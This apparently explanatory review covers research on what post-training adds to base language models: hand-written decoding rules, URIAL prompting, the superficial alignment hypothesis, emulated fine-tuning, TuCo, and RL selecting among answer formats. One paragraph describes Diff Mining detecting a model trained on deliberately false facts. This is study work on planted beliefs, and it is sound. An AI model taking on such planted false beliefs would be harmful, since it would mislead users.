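If such different kinds of training all lead to instruction following, the change they make to the base model may be a simple one. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing a change by hand, without any training. They combined Llama-2-7B with a second "model" of about 20 lines of code, using a product of the two:

combined(w | text so far) = base(w | text so far) · rules(w | text so far) / Z.

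Here w is a possible next token and Z rescales the result, as before. Because the formula multiplies the two models' probabilities, a token needs a reasonable probability from both to rank highest, whereas with an average, a high probability from one would be enough. The code gives each token a score s, which multiplies its probability by e^s before rescaling. The formula has the same form as the one for training with a KL penalty, with s in place of r/β, but it applies to one token at a time.

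The first rule makes the response stop, since base models otherwise tend to keep writing. It adds 15 × (tokens written so far) / 250 to the score of the token that ends the text. After 100 tokens the addition is 6, which multiplies that token's odds by about 400. After 250 tokens the factor is over 3 million.

The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts throughout the response. It lowers the score of the opening angle bracket by 4, which divides its probability by about 55, because base models often just repeat the turn markers. It lowers "I" by 5 and "should" by 6 because base models used them in needless refusals and phrases such as "I don't know". It raises line breaks, the exclamation mark, and symbols for lists and headings by 1 each.

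The third rule subtracts 1.5 from the logit of every token that has already appeared, which cuts the token's probability to about 22 per cent of what it was. Hewitt and colleagues added it because base models would write a sensible first sentence and then produce variations on it. In the published code, words in the instruction also count as having appeared, so the rule discourages the model from repeating the request too.

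With all three rules, Llama-2-7B had a 24.4 per cent win rate against its instruction-tuned version, slightly higher than after tuning on maths or poetry. Removing the first rule lowered the rate to 10.4 per cent, removing the second to 16.3 and removing the third to 14.3. None of the rules contains information about what an instruction is or which answer suits which request, so the base model must have supplied all of it.

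Hewitt and colleagues say "Probably not" to the idea that tuning teaches these rules, and offer the rules only as proof that some simple change is enough. They also put their own knowledge into the rules, because they had seen how base models go wrong and adjusted the scores on 56 practice instructions. The results were not especially good. Of the three answers they print, they think only one, on how to play kickball, is really good.

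### A prompt in place of training

A year before that experiment, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues measured how much tuned and base models differ at each token (*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, 2023). They had Llama-2-7B-chat write a response by taking its most probable token at each step. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the response so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token.

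Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7 per cent of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2 per cent were among its top three. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The tokens that differed, such as "Hello", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "Remember", often set a tone or a structure. The two models mostly agreed on words that carried facts.

These percentages don't show how a base model would respond on its own, because it ranked each token after text that the chat model had written. Once a response has opened with "Thank you for asking! The", the text is plainly an answer, and the base model is much less likely to treat the instruction as one item in a list, as GPT-3 did in the moon-landing example. Lin and colleagues found that the differences were largest in the first few positions and shrank from there, as one would expect if the opening determines how the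 model reads the instruction. A base model writing the whole response itself might never produce such an opening. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that even if a weak chess engine agrees with a strong one on 95 per cent of moves, it can be very hard to know which of the others to change.

Lin and colleagues then tried to supply the right opening without training. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before the user's instruction. The text describes a helpful, honest assistant and gives three example instructions answered in the style of a chatbot, with a friendly start, a detailed list and a short summary. Language models scored the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, safety and three other qualities.

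| Model and method | Average score (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, simple template only | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, plainly written examples | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (post-trained) | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (post-trained) | 4.44 |

Plain examples also show the model that instructions get answers, but they helped much less than the restyled ones. Part of URIAL's gain therefore comes from a style that the judges rate highly, in addition to the change in how the model reads instructions. Llama-2-7B gained most in safety, where its score rose from 1.57 to 4.29. One of the three examples in the prompt gives a considerate reply to someone who wants to torture a friend, which shows the model how to handle such requests.

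LIMA, response tuning and URIAL all give the base model the information that the text is a conversation and that the next speaker is a helpful assistant. To read an instruction, the model must still work out which task the user wants, and it does that largely with what it learned in pre-training.

### Following instructions well

The response-tuned model won 43.3 per cent of its contests, less than the half expected if it matched its opponent. An and colleagues looked at what response-tuned models lack, using a test that splits each of 500 instructions into separate requirements and counts how many a response meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77 per cent of the requirements after training on instructions with responses and 69 per cent after training on responses alone. For the larger Gemma 2 model, the figures were 79 and 74 per cent.

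One prompt asked for five exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model wrote suitable questions, but put the keywords first, separated them with commas and added unrequested notes. The model trained on instruction-response pairs got the layout right. Both models treated the prompt as an instruction and understood the subject. Including instructions in the training data seems to have made the second model follow the details of the request more closely.

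Win rates can hide large differences in accuracy. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the maths copy 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths copy's 0.24 per cent. A judge that favours a chatbot's manner this strongly can detect when a model has begun to answer like an assistant, but it is a poor test of whether the answers are right. The 43.3 per cent win rate in AlpacaEval is therefore strong evidence that response-tuned models follow instructions at all, but weaker evidence of how well they do it.

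### Is post-training only about style?

The hypothesis predicts that a small set of examples is enough. An online essay, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, argues that this prediction is wrong and criticizes Zhou and colleagues for reporting no benchmark tests. Response quality stayed flat when Zhou and colleagues used up to 16 times as many training examples, but they measured quality by ChatGPT's ratings of helpfulness.

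Raghavendra and colleagues used tests with checkable answers and found no such plateau. Across maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps, scores rose roughly as D^(1/b), where D is the number of training examples and b is a constant for each model and task, so each doubling of the data multiplied the score by roughly the same factor. In maths and multi-step questions, formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. The hypothesis therefore seems right about format but wrong, or at least incomplete, about the rest.

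A higher score after tuning doesn't always mean a new ability, though. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compares how well OLMo 2 models keep track of things in a story before and after instruction tuning. On a test with explicit questions, tuning added up to 52.4 percentage points. On an implicit test of the same ability, it added nothing, and one model fell from 88.5 to 78 per cent. The base models already had the ability but did badly when explicit questions tested it. The maths results are harder to explain this way, because reasoning errors kept falling after the models got the format right.

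In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two parts inside the network. A language model's last layer turns the model's internal summary of the text into a score for each possible next token. They trained only this layer of a Llama 2 base model to match the chat model's probabilities. They argue that whatever the base model gains from this is superficial, because the way it processes the context hasn't changed.

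The altered models became as safe as the chat models on tests of toxic and harmful output. They recovered on average 78 per cent of the chat models' gain on a test of truthfulness, but only 58 per cent of the gain in maths. In one example about a bakery bill, the base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. Changing the style of the answer with the new last layer also made most of the working correct. The model set out the problem step by step and found the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694, the total the chat model gave.

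Whether the last layer is the right place to draw the line is doubtful. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to call only this kind of change superficial, and they show that other methods reach higher scores while adding less information. They propose to measure the information directly. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is

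C(T at δ | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on the task T when it can use the model θ.

The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights, so prompting and fine-tuning are comparable. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available. No one can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but every program that works sets an upper limit on it.

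For most of their experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used checkpoints from the end of the first pre-training stage, before Olmo 3's midtraining on a mix of instruction data. All their base models started below 30 per cent on the school maths test. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 150 kilobytes brought it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs added little. This also answers Raghavendra and colleagues, because a task can require a lot of data to reach the highest scores but very little to get most of the way there.

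The restated hypothesis is easier to defend, partly because it is weaker. It no longer mentions style or format, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. The restatement is more useful for comparing the stages of training. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, the best score they could get from an untrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 26.6 per cent. After pre-training it was 68.5 per cent, but reaching that score took a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little. Post-training had included training data for this test, which may account for part of the drop in program length. A user who types a bare instruction adds almost no bits, so a score that requires 3 megabytes has little bearing on how the model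 reads instructions by default.

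## Adding one model's fine-tuning to another model's pre-training

Post-training a model with 70 billion parameters costs far more than post-training one with 7 billion. In 2023 Mitchell and colleagues introduced emulated fine-tuning, which estimates how the larger model would respond after post-training without actually training it. The method takes the large base model's log-probabilities and adds the difference between a small tuned model's log-probabilities and those of its own base. For Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, the sum is

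base 70B + (chat 7B − base 7B).

Swapping the sizes combines a small base model with a large model's fine-tuning. Researchers can compare the two combinations to test which abilities grow with the scale of pre-training and which with the scale of fine-tuning. This is hard to test directly on a base model, because how well it appears to follow instructions depends heavily on the prompt.

### From the KL-penalty formula to a sum

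The derivation starts from the reward implied by a tuned model and its base. For a small model S, with β set to 1 because it cancels, this is

r_S(x, y) = log(tuned_S(y | x) / base_S(y | x)).

The next step puts this reward into the KL-penalty formula, with a large base model L in place of the small one:

emulated(y | x) = base_L(y | x) · exp(r_S(x, y)) / Z(x).

This is the best solution for a large model trained on the small model's implied reward. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the formula to one token at a time. With w for the next token and t for the prompt and response so far,

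log emulated(w | t) = log base_L(w | t) + log tuned_S(w | t) − log base_S(w | t) − log Z(t).

This last step is an approximation. It rescales the probabilities at each token without looking ahead, so it can choose a token that leads to a response the whole-response formula would make unlikely.

### Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Their small tuned model responds with a place but does not reliably favor the right city. The small base model gives high probability to two cities and to the year of birth. The large base model has the facts right, but it also gives the year as a possible answer.

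The probabilities below and the choice of Boston as the wrong city are invented. Suppose the response so far is "Yo-Yo Ma was born in". The small base and tuned models would probably agree on most of those words, so adding the difference between them would change little, but they disagree on the next token.

| Next token (invented numbers) | Small base | Small tuned | Tuned ÷ base | Large base | Combination |
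|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 30% | 49% | 1.63 | 38% | 91% |
| Boston | 30% | 49% | 1.63 | 2% | 5% |
| 1955 | 40% | 2% | 0.05 | 60% | 4% |

Multiplying the large base model's shares by the ratios gives about 0.62, 0.03 and 0.03, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the last column. Both cities have the same ratio, so Paris's share is still 19 times Boston's, as it was in the large base model. The year had the largest share in that model but now has almost none.

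The same calculation then determines what follows "Paris". Suppose the small tuned model puts 80 per cent on a full stop and 20 per cent on a comma, while its base model puts 40 per cent on the full stop and 60 per cent on the comma. If the large base model is evenly split, the combination gives the full stop about 86 per cent, so the response probably ends there instead of continuing into a biography.

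In real responses, too, most tokens barely change. When Mitchell and colleagues compared the combination with the small chat model on a question about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the large shifts were at the calorie figure and the word "weight". Because most tokens barely change, they could have the small chat model draft several tokens and the other models check them together. This produced the same output nearly 2.5 times faster.

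### Larger pre-training against larger fine-tuning

The main experiment used the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon model families, with Vicuna as the tuned version of Llama 1. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the large base models had 65, 70 and 180 billion, respectively. Mitchell and colleagues tested the models on 256 everyday requests from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dialogues and 256 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five". GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response and measured helpfulness by estimating the chance that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied.

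The table puts the small tuned model at 0 and the large tuned model at 1. Up-scaling combines a large model's pre-training with a small model's fine-tuning, and down-scaling does the reverse.

| Models and prompts | Factuality, up-scaled | Factuality, down-scaled | Helpfulness, up-scaled | Helpfulness, down-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, dialogues | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2, dialogues | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
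| Falcon, dialogues | 0.58 | −2.39 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Llama 1, questions | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, questions | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Falcon, questions | 0.58 | −1.53 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Published average | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

On average, up-scaling produced 67 per cent of the gain in factuality but only 30 per cent of the gain in helpfulness. Down-scaling produced 73 per cent of the gain in helpfulness. The helpfulness pattern holds in all six rows, and the factuality pattern holds in every row except the one for Llama 1 on the questions.

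The published average for down-scaled factuality is misleading. It matches the six rows only if Falcon's negative scores are counted as zero; with those scores included, the average is about −0.35. Giving the small Falcon model the large one's fine-tuning made it much less accurate than the ordinary small chat model. Some of that drop may have occurred because hardware limits forced the large Falcon models to run at reduced numerical precision in this test.

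GPT-4's fact-checking was also noisy. On 100 responses, it agreed with human raters about whether a response contained any error only 61 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent by chance. Mitchell and colleagues then checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and agreed with GPT-4 in 77 per cent of them. That supports using GPT-4 over hurried crowd workers, but small differences in the table are weak evidence.

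Helpfulness depends on more than reading the request correctly. A response that gives Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth instead of the city would score badly, but so might one that gives the right city with too little detail. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reading requests more accurately.

Developers can also use the method to mix two kinds of fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to be helpful and another to be harmless, then added a weighted average of the two differences to the base model. Changing the weighting smoothly shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness with no further training, and using the 70-billion-parameter base model improved the available trade-offs.

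### Training the difference directly

Emulated fine-tuning must run three models for every token. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, reduce this to two by training the reward directly. They freeze a base model and add the output of a second network to its log-probabilities. They then train only the second network, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning to raise the probability that the sum gives to the correct next token. That network can later supply the reward for a different base model with the same vocabulary.

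With a reward moved from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to the 13-billion one, each token took 27.8 milliseconds, compared with 39.8 for emulated fine-tuning and 26.0 for the base model alone. Scores on maths and instruction following were comparable to those of emulated fine-tuning. In one maths problem, the larger Llama 3 base model on its own was most likely to jump straight to the number 33. Adding the reward changed the response from a bare answer to worked steps. The model wrote 6, the next step in a calculation that ended correctly at 21.

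Chijiwa and colleagues prove that such a transfer is safe when the old and new base models are similar. If the KL divergence between them is at most a small number ε, and the reward does not favour any token too extremely, the divergence between the two resulting models is at most on the order of √ε. The guarantee is weak when the new base model behaves very differently from the old one, and that difference is often why people want a new base model.

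On a coding test, rewards trained with the smallest Falcon 3 model pushed the 7- and 10-billion-parameter versions below their untuned scores. The small model had hardly improved at code during training, so Chijiwa and colleagues think the reward had no coding ability to transfer and acted as noise.

### Splitting the computation behind one response

Log-probabilities describe only a model's output, but *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) divides the computation that produces it. A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates those numbers by adding its output to them. At each layer, Nuti and colleagues feed the tuned model's current numbers into both the tuned layer and the matching layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pre-training component, and the tuned layer's output minus the base layer's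 is the fine-tuning component.

They add up each component over all layers at the last token of the prompt, giving totals P and F, and define the tuning contribution as

TuCo = |F| / (|P| + |F|),

where |·| is the sum of the absolute values. A score of 0 means that fine-tuning added nothing, and higher scores mean that it added more relative to pre-training.

To check that F affects behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuning component by factors from 0.75 to 1.25. Raising it by a quarter increased the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 per cent. They infer that the fine-tuning data strongly represents those beliefs, but they tested the model's answers, not the data.

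Fine-tuning also contributes more, as measured by TuCo, when the text resembles a chat. Nuti and colleagues compared conversations between people and an assistant with web passages. A random conversation had a higher TuCo than a random web passage at least 89 per cent of the time for eight of nine models, and 63 per cent of the time for the ninth. Chance would be 50 per cent. Conversations and web passages differ in layout as well as content, so the comparison does not show which of these the models respond to.

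A high TuCo score doesn't mean that the base model would have responded differently. In one test, the prompt contained several examples of refusals followed by a harmless question. As the number of examples grew, the final states of the base and tuned models at first became more alike, while TuCo rose. The pre-training component also doesn't show how the base model behaves on its own, because its layers receive values that earlier tuned layers have already altered.

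### What the difference inherits from its base model

Mitchell and colleagues treat the base model's log-probabilities as the knowledge from pre-training, and the difference between the fine-tuned and base log-probabilities as the capabilities from fine-tuning. There is good evidence that this difference can be useful apart from the model that produced it. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used it as a reward for training another model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. Reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 28.5 to 51.3 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model that began at 56.7 per cent fell to about 50 when trained to imitate the small model, but reached 63.1 when trained with the small model's difference as the reward.

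The difference between a tuned model and its base may also include effects the developer doesn't want to transfer. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a base model's token scores from the tuned model's on ordinary web text and lists the tokens that rise most. One model had trained on false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. Even on unrelated text, its rising tokens included "Cake", "Bakery" and fragments in capitals that matched the headings of its training documents. Adding this difference to a larger model would probably make some of these tokens more likely there too.

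The size of the difference is another problem. Under the KL-penalty formula, the difference equals r/β plus a constant for each prompt, and Feng and colleagues point out that one cannot recover r and β separately from two checkpoints. Adding the difference at full strength assumes that the penalty used for the small model also suits the large one. *Proxy OPD* (2026) warns that direct transfer can be too aggressive for a similar reason, and adds a penalty for moving away from the new model's own base.

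The most serious objection is that the "fine-tuning part" depends on how the small base model behaved before fine-tuning. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, suppose the small base model had seen many questions with answers during midtraining, and already gave 1955 only 2 per cent and each city 49 per cent. If fine-tuning didn't change those shares, every ratio would be 1, so adding the difference would do nothing and the large base model would still put 60 per cent on the year. The small tuned model is the same in both versions of the example, but the "fine-tuning part" corrects the large model's reading only in the original version.

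Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related experiment in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*. They varied only the base model they subtracted from one tuned model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning on maths. Like Feng and colleagues, they trained target models on the difference instead of adding it when the model responds, so their results apply only indirectly to emulated fine-tuning. The table shows the change in two target models' average scores on eight maths competitions.

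| Base model subtracted | Change in Qwen3-8B (from 18.4) | Change in Qwen2.5-7B (from 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the tuned model's own base | +26.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +25.9 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +29.1 | +6.7 |

The older Qwen2.5 model improved only when the subtracted base came from its own generation, and then only to 8.5. Similarity between the target and the subtracted base can't fully explain the results, because the Qwen3 target gained most when the subtracted base was the one least like it. Transfer also doesn't always require related models. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports that the tuning difference of a small OLMo 2 model improved a Llama 3.1 base model after conversion to bytes removed the mismatch between their vocabularies.

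Wu and colleagues turned a loss into a gain for Qwen2.5-7B without changing the tuned model. The difference therefore depends on both models in a pair, so it can't isolate what the fine-tuning examples contributed.

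## Three ways of answering in the corpus, one left after reinforcement learning

A researcher who builds the training corpus can trace a behaviour to the data it came from, which isn't possible by subtracting one finished model from another. The researcher includes several recognisable ways of answering the same kind of question, then checks which survive later training. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on text in which maths problems had answers in up to three formats. They then applied RL, and one format usually took over.

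### A corpus with marked answers

Most of the corpora contained two collections of mathematical documents and varying amounts of three sets of problems with answers written by language models.

| Set | Problems with answers | Format of the answers | Identifying mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function | The function's name, always the same |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code, then the result | Tags around the code |
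| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Prose ending in a boxed result | Neither of the other two marks |

Suppose a problem asks how many crayons Martha has if she starts with 18, loses half of them and buys 20 more. An answer in TinyGSM's format would be a function that opens by repeating the problem and returns 29. An answer in OpenMathInstruct1's format would have a few tagged lines of code before the result, and one in OpenMathInstruct2's format would work through the sum in prose. A program can search thousands of answers for these code markers and match each answer to the dataset it imitates. The prose label is the least certain, because it covers every answer without marked code, including prose that the model learned from the mathematical documents.

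Zhao and colleagues joined each problem to its answer as plain text, without chat markers. When the resulting models are given only a maths problem, several answer formats are likely, and the problem's wording gives little indication of which should follow.

The reinforcement learning stage used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model wrote eight answers to each training problem, and each answer scored 1 if its result was right and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on format, so training could make a format more common only if answers in that format were right more often.

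### The rarer format can win

With all three sets in its corpus, the 150-million-parameter model was answering almost entirely in TinyGSM's format before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training problems). Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period.

Another model had trained on TinyGSM and on four passes through OpenMathInstruct1. At first, it gave 62 per cent of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28 per cent in TinyGSM's. Within an epoch it, too, had switched mostly to TinyGSM's format.

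A calculation in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) helps to explain how a minority format can win. The models there learn a puzzle about strings of bits from a mixture of long worked solutions and short bare answers. After pre-training, the long solutions are right every time, while the short answers are guesses and are right half the time. If a share p of the responses are long, their share of the correct responses is

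p / (p + (1 − p)/2).

Training on the correct responses therefore doubles the odds of a long solution. If the short answers remain guesses, each further round doubles them again. A 10 per cent share of long solutions rises to 18 per cent, then 31, 47 and 64 per cent, and passes 99 per cent in the tenth round. If TinyGSM's answers were right twice as often as OpenMathInstruct1's (an invented ratio), they would be ahead after two rounds by the same arithmetic.

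This explanation fails when Zhao and colleagues double the number of passes over OpenMathInstruct1 from four to eight. The new model began with similar proportions of the two formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate. Yet RL drove it almost entirely to OpenMathInstruct1's format, and overall accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of RL but don't identify the cause, which may be memorisation. They measured accuracy on test problems, but RL rewarded answers to GSM8K's training problems, from which OpenMathInstruct1 is partly derived. After eight passes, the model may have been more accurate in OpenMathInstruct1's format on those training problems than its test scores suggest.

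### The KL penalty and the loss of variety

These runs used a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.001, and removing the penalty made little difference. At 0.01, the model trained on all three sets still answered mostly in TinyGSM's format, but it continued to give some answers in prose. Final accuracy was about the same.

The stronger penalty also preserved variety in the model's answers, which Zhao and colleagues measured with pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is right. Pass@64 held steady with the stronger penalty but fell slightly by the end of training with the weaker one, even though the model's most probable answer was right more often than before. A likely reason for the fall is that some problems were easier for the model to solve in prose, which it had stopped using.

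A small difference in accuracy is enough to produce this pattern. If a model can't predict which of its prose answers will be right, reinforcement learning can only make prose as a whole more or less common. Suppose prose answers are right 3 percentage points less often than answers in TinyGSM's format. The KL-penalty formula, applied to whole formats, then multiplies the odds in favour of TinyGSM's format by e^(0.03/β), which is about 20 when β is 0.01 and about 10 trillion when β is 0.001.

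The outcome also depends on the algorithm. The results so far come from PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. With GRPO, a close relative, the model converged on TinyGSM's format even at the stronger penalty. Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration. They sampled 64 answers per problem, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the base model on them. Repeating this changed the mix of formats only slightly, probably because each round restarted from the same base model.

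### What decides the winner

The 1-billion-parameter model favoured different formats from the smaller model. Trained on all three sets, it moved to prose, although prose was its least common format at the start and TinyGSM's format was more accurate. It also finished with higher accuracy than the smaller one.

| Parameters | Question-and-answer sets in the corpus | Winning format | Most common at the start? | More accurate at the start? |
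|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | No | Yes |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 8 × OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
| 1 billion | All three | Prose | No | No |

In most runs with the smaller model, the format that was most accurate after pre-training became dominant, so accuracy is the best single predictor at that size. But neither accuracy nor frequency predicts all three results, and the dominant format changed with model size even when the corpus stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model can better answer correctly in natural language, while the smaller one relies on simpler, more predictable code. If so, how much a format can improve during RL may matter more than its initial accuracy.

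RL also changed how models answered within a single format. A model trained only on TinyGSM still improved, and it settled on one kind of quotation mark for the comment that repeats the problem. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three sets rose from 33.4 to 43.8 per cent on MATH-500, a harder test, after RL on GSM8K alone. GPT-4.5 classified most of the errors that RL had corrected as misreadings of the question or faulty reasoning, and fewer as arithmetic slips. This suggests the model had improved at more than choosing a format, though the conclusion relies on one language model's classification of another's mistakes.

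*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a different measurement and found a larger role for format. It scored each answer twice, once for being correct in the required format and once for being correct in any format. Short RL runs raised the first score a lot and the second much less.

### Keeping more than one pattern

RL can leave more than one pattern if different patterns work better on different problems. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model an unfamiliar arithmetic in which symbols replace numbers. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several steps, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. The model can work forwards or backwards on either kind, but forwards suits the first and backwards the second.

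One copy of the model was fine-tuned on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture, and all three were then trained with RL on longer problems. The forward copy's score barely changed, from 57.0 to 58.3 per cent, while the backward copy's rose from 24.5 to 50.8. The mixed copy went from 47.0 to 95.7 per cent by learning which method suited which problem. When 90 per cent of the RL problems gave a starting number, about 90 per cent of the mixed copy's solutions worked forwards. It was matching methods to problems, though that total alone might suggest that RL had amplified one habit.

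In *Echo Chamber*, by contrast, any format could be used for any problem, so keeping several was less useful. Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced their methods in supervised fine-tuning, so the patterns RL selects among don't have to come from pre-training.

### How much the corpus must supply

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, asked when RL adds ability instead of redistributing what the model already has. They trained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems and set the difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations.

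On problems in that range, RL made the first answer right more often but did not improve pass@128, the chance that any of 128 attempts succeeds. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations did raise pass@128 on harder problems, including some with up to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues use these results to reconcile *Echo Chamber* with studies that report new abilities. Zhao and colleagues' corpora covered ordinary school maths well, which left little room for RL to add anything.

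They also varied how often the corpus mentioned a particular setting, such as a zoo or a school. The models saw many problems in one setting, but only the simplest two-operation problems in another. RL then used both settings equally. When the rarer setting made up 0.1 per cent of pre-training or less, the models failed to carry their skills over to it. At 1 per cent they succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. A small amount of relevant text can therefore be enough for RL to build on, though the 1 per cent figure comes from a synthetic corpus and may not hold for web text.

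Midtraining on problems at the edge of the model's ability also helped. With the same total compute, midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems.

### Random rewards

RL may amplify an already strong pattern even when the rewards are meaningless. *Spurious Rewards* describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that often writes Python to work through maths problems, although it cannot run the code. After training with random rewards, the share of answers that used code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. The proposed cause is clipping, which limits how far each update can move the model and can favour responses that were already likely.

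Researchers dispute how much of the accuracy gain reflects better reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that the model could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of each, against 3.8 per cent for a Llama model, so it had probably seen many of them before. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always move a model towards code. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), correct rewards moved the ordinary Qwen2.5 base model from code to prose.

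Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards depends on the range of prompts. Random rewards on 100 maths prompts improved the Qwen maths model, but on 10,000 varied prompts they barely helped on one maths test and lowered its score on another. In Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, random rewards on the 100 maths prompts cut GSM8K accuracy from 86 to about 32 per cent but left general scores nearly intact. On varied prompts, the model's maths, knowledge and instruction-following scores all collapsed. They conclude that repeated training on a narrow range of prompts strengthens whatever the model already tends to do on those prompts, right or wrong.

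### The last text before post-training

The models trained with four and eight passes through OpenMathInstruct1 began RL with similar proportions of each format but ended with opposite proportions. They evidently differed before RL in some other way that affected the result. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a comparable hidden difference in how models respond to harmful requests.

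The experiment used six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy trained on a further 500 million tokens from a single kind of source, such as web pages, mathematical text or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

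After fine-tuning, the web copy and the safety copy scored within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. Lu and colleagues then applied preference training for general helpfulness, which makes models refuse less. Averaged over three tests, the web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. RL on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward unrelated to refusal, gave the same pattern. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

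The order of the text mattered as much as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same filtered web text and safety text, in opposite orders. On one test of harmful requests, preference training lowered the refusal rate by 2.6 points in the copy trained on the safety text last, and by 12.7 points in the copy trained on it first. Text about norms for AI systems gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. This suggests that the safety copy was probably not just repeating phrases from its training text.

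The average protection shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the 500 million tokens were added after 4 trillion others instead of 49 billion. The added text's share of training seems to matter more than its number of tokens. At the early checkpoint, the added text was about 1 per cent of everything before it. Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining is about 1.7 per cent of its main pre-training run, so a similar effect is plausible in a full-sized model, although Olmo 3's mix is far more varied than a single source.

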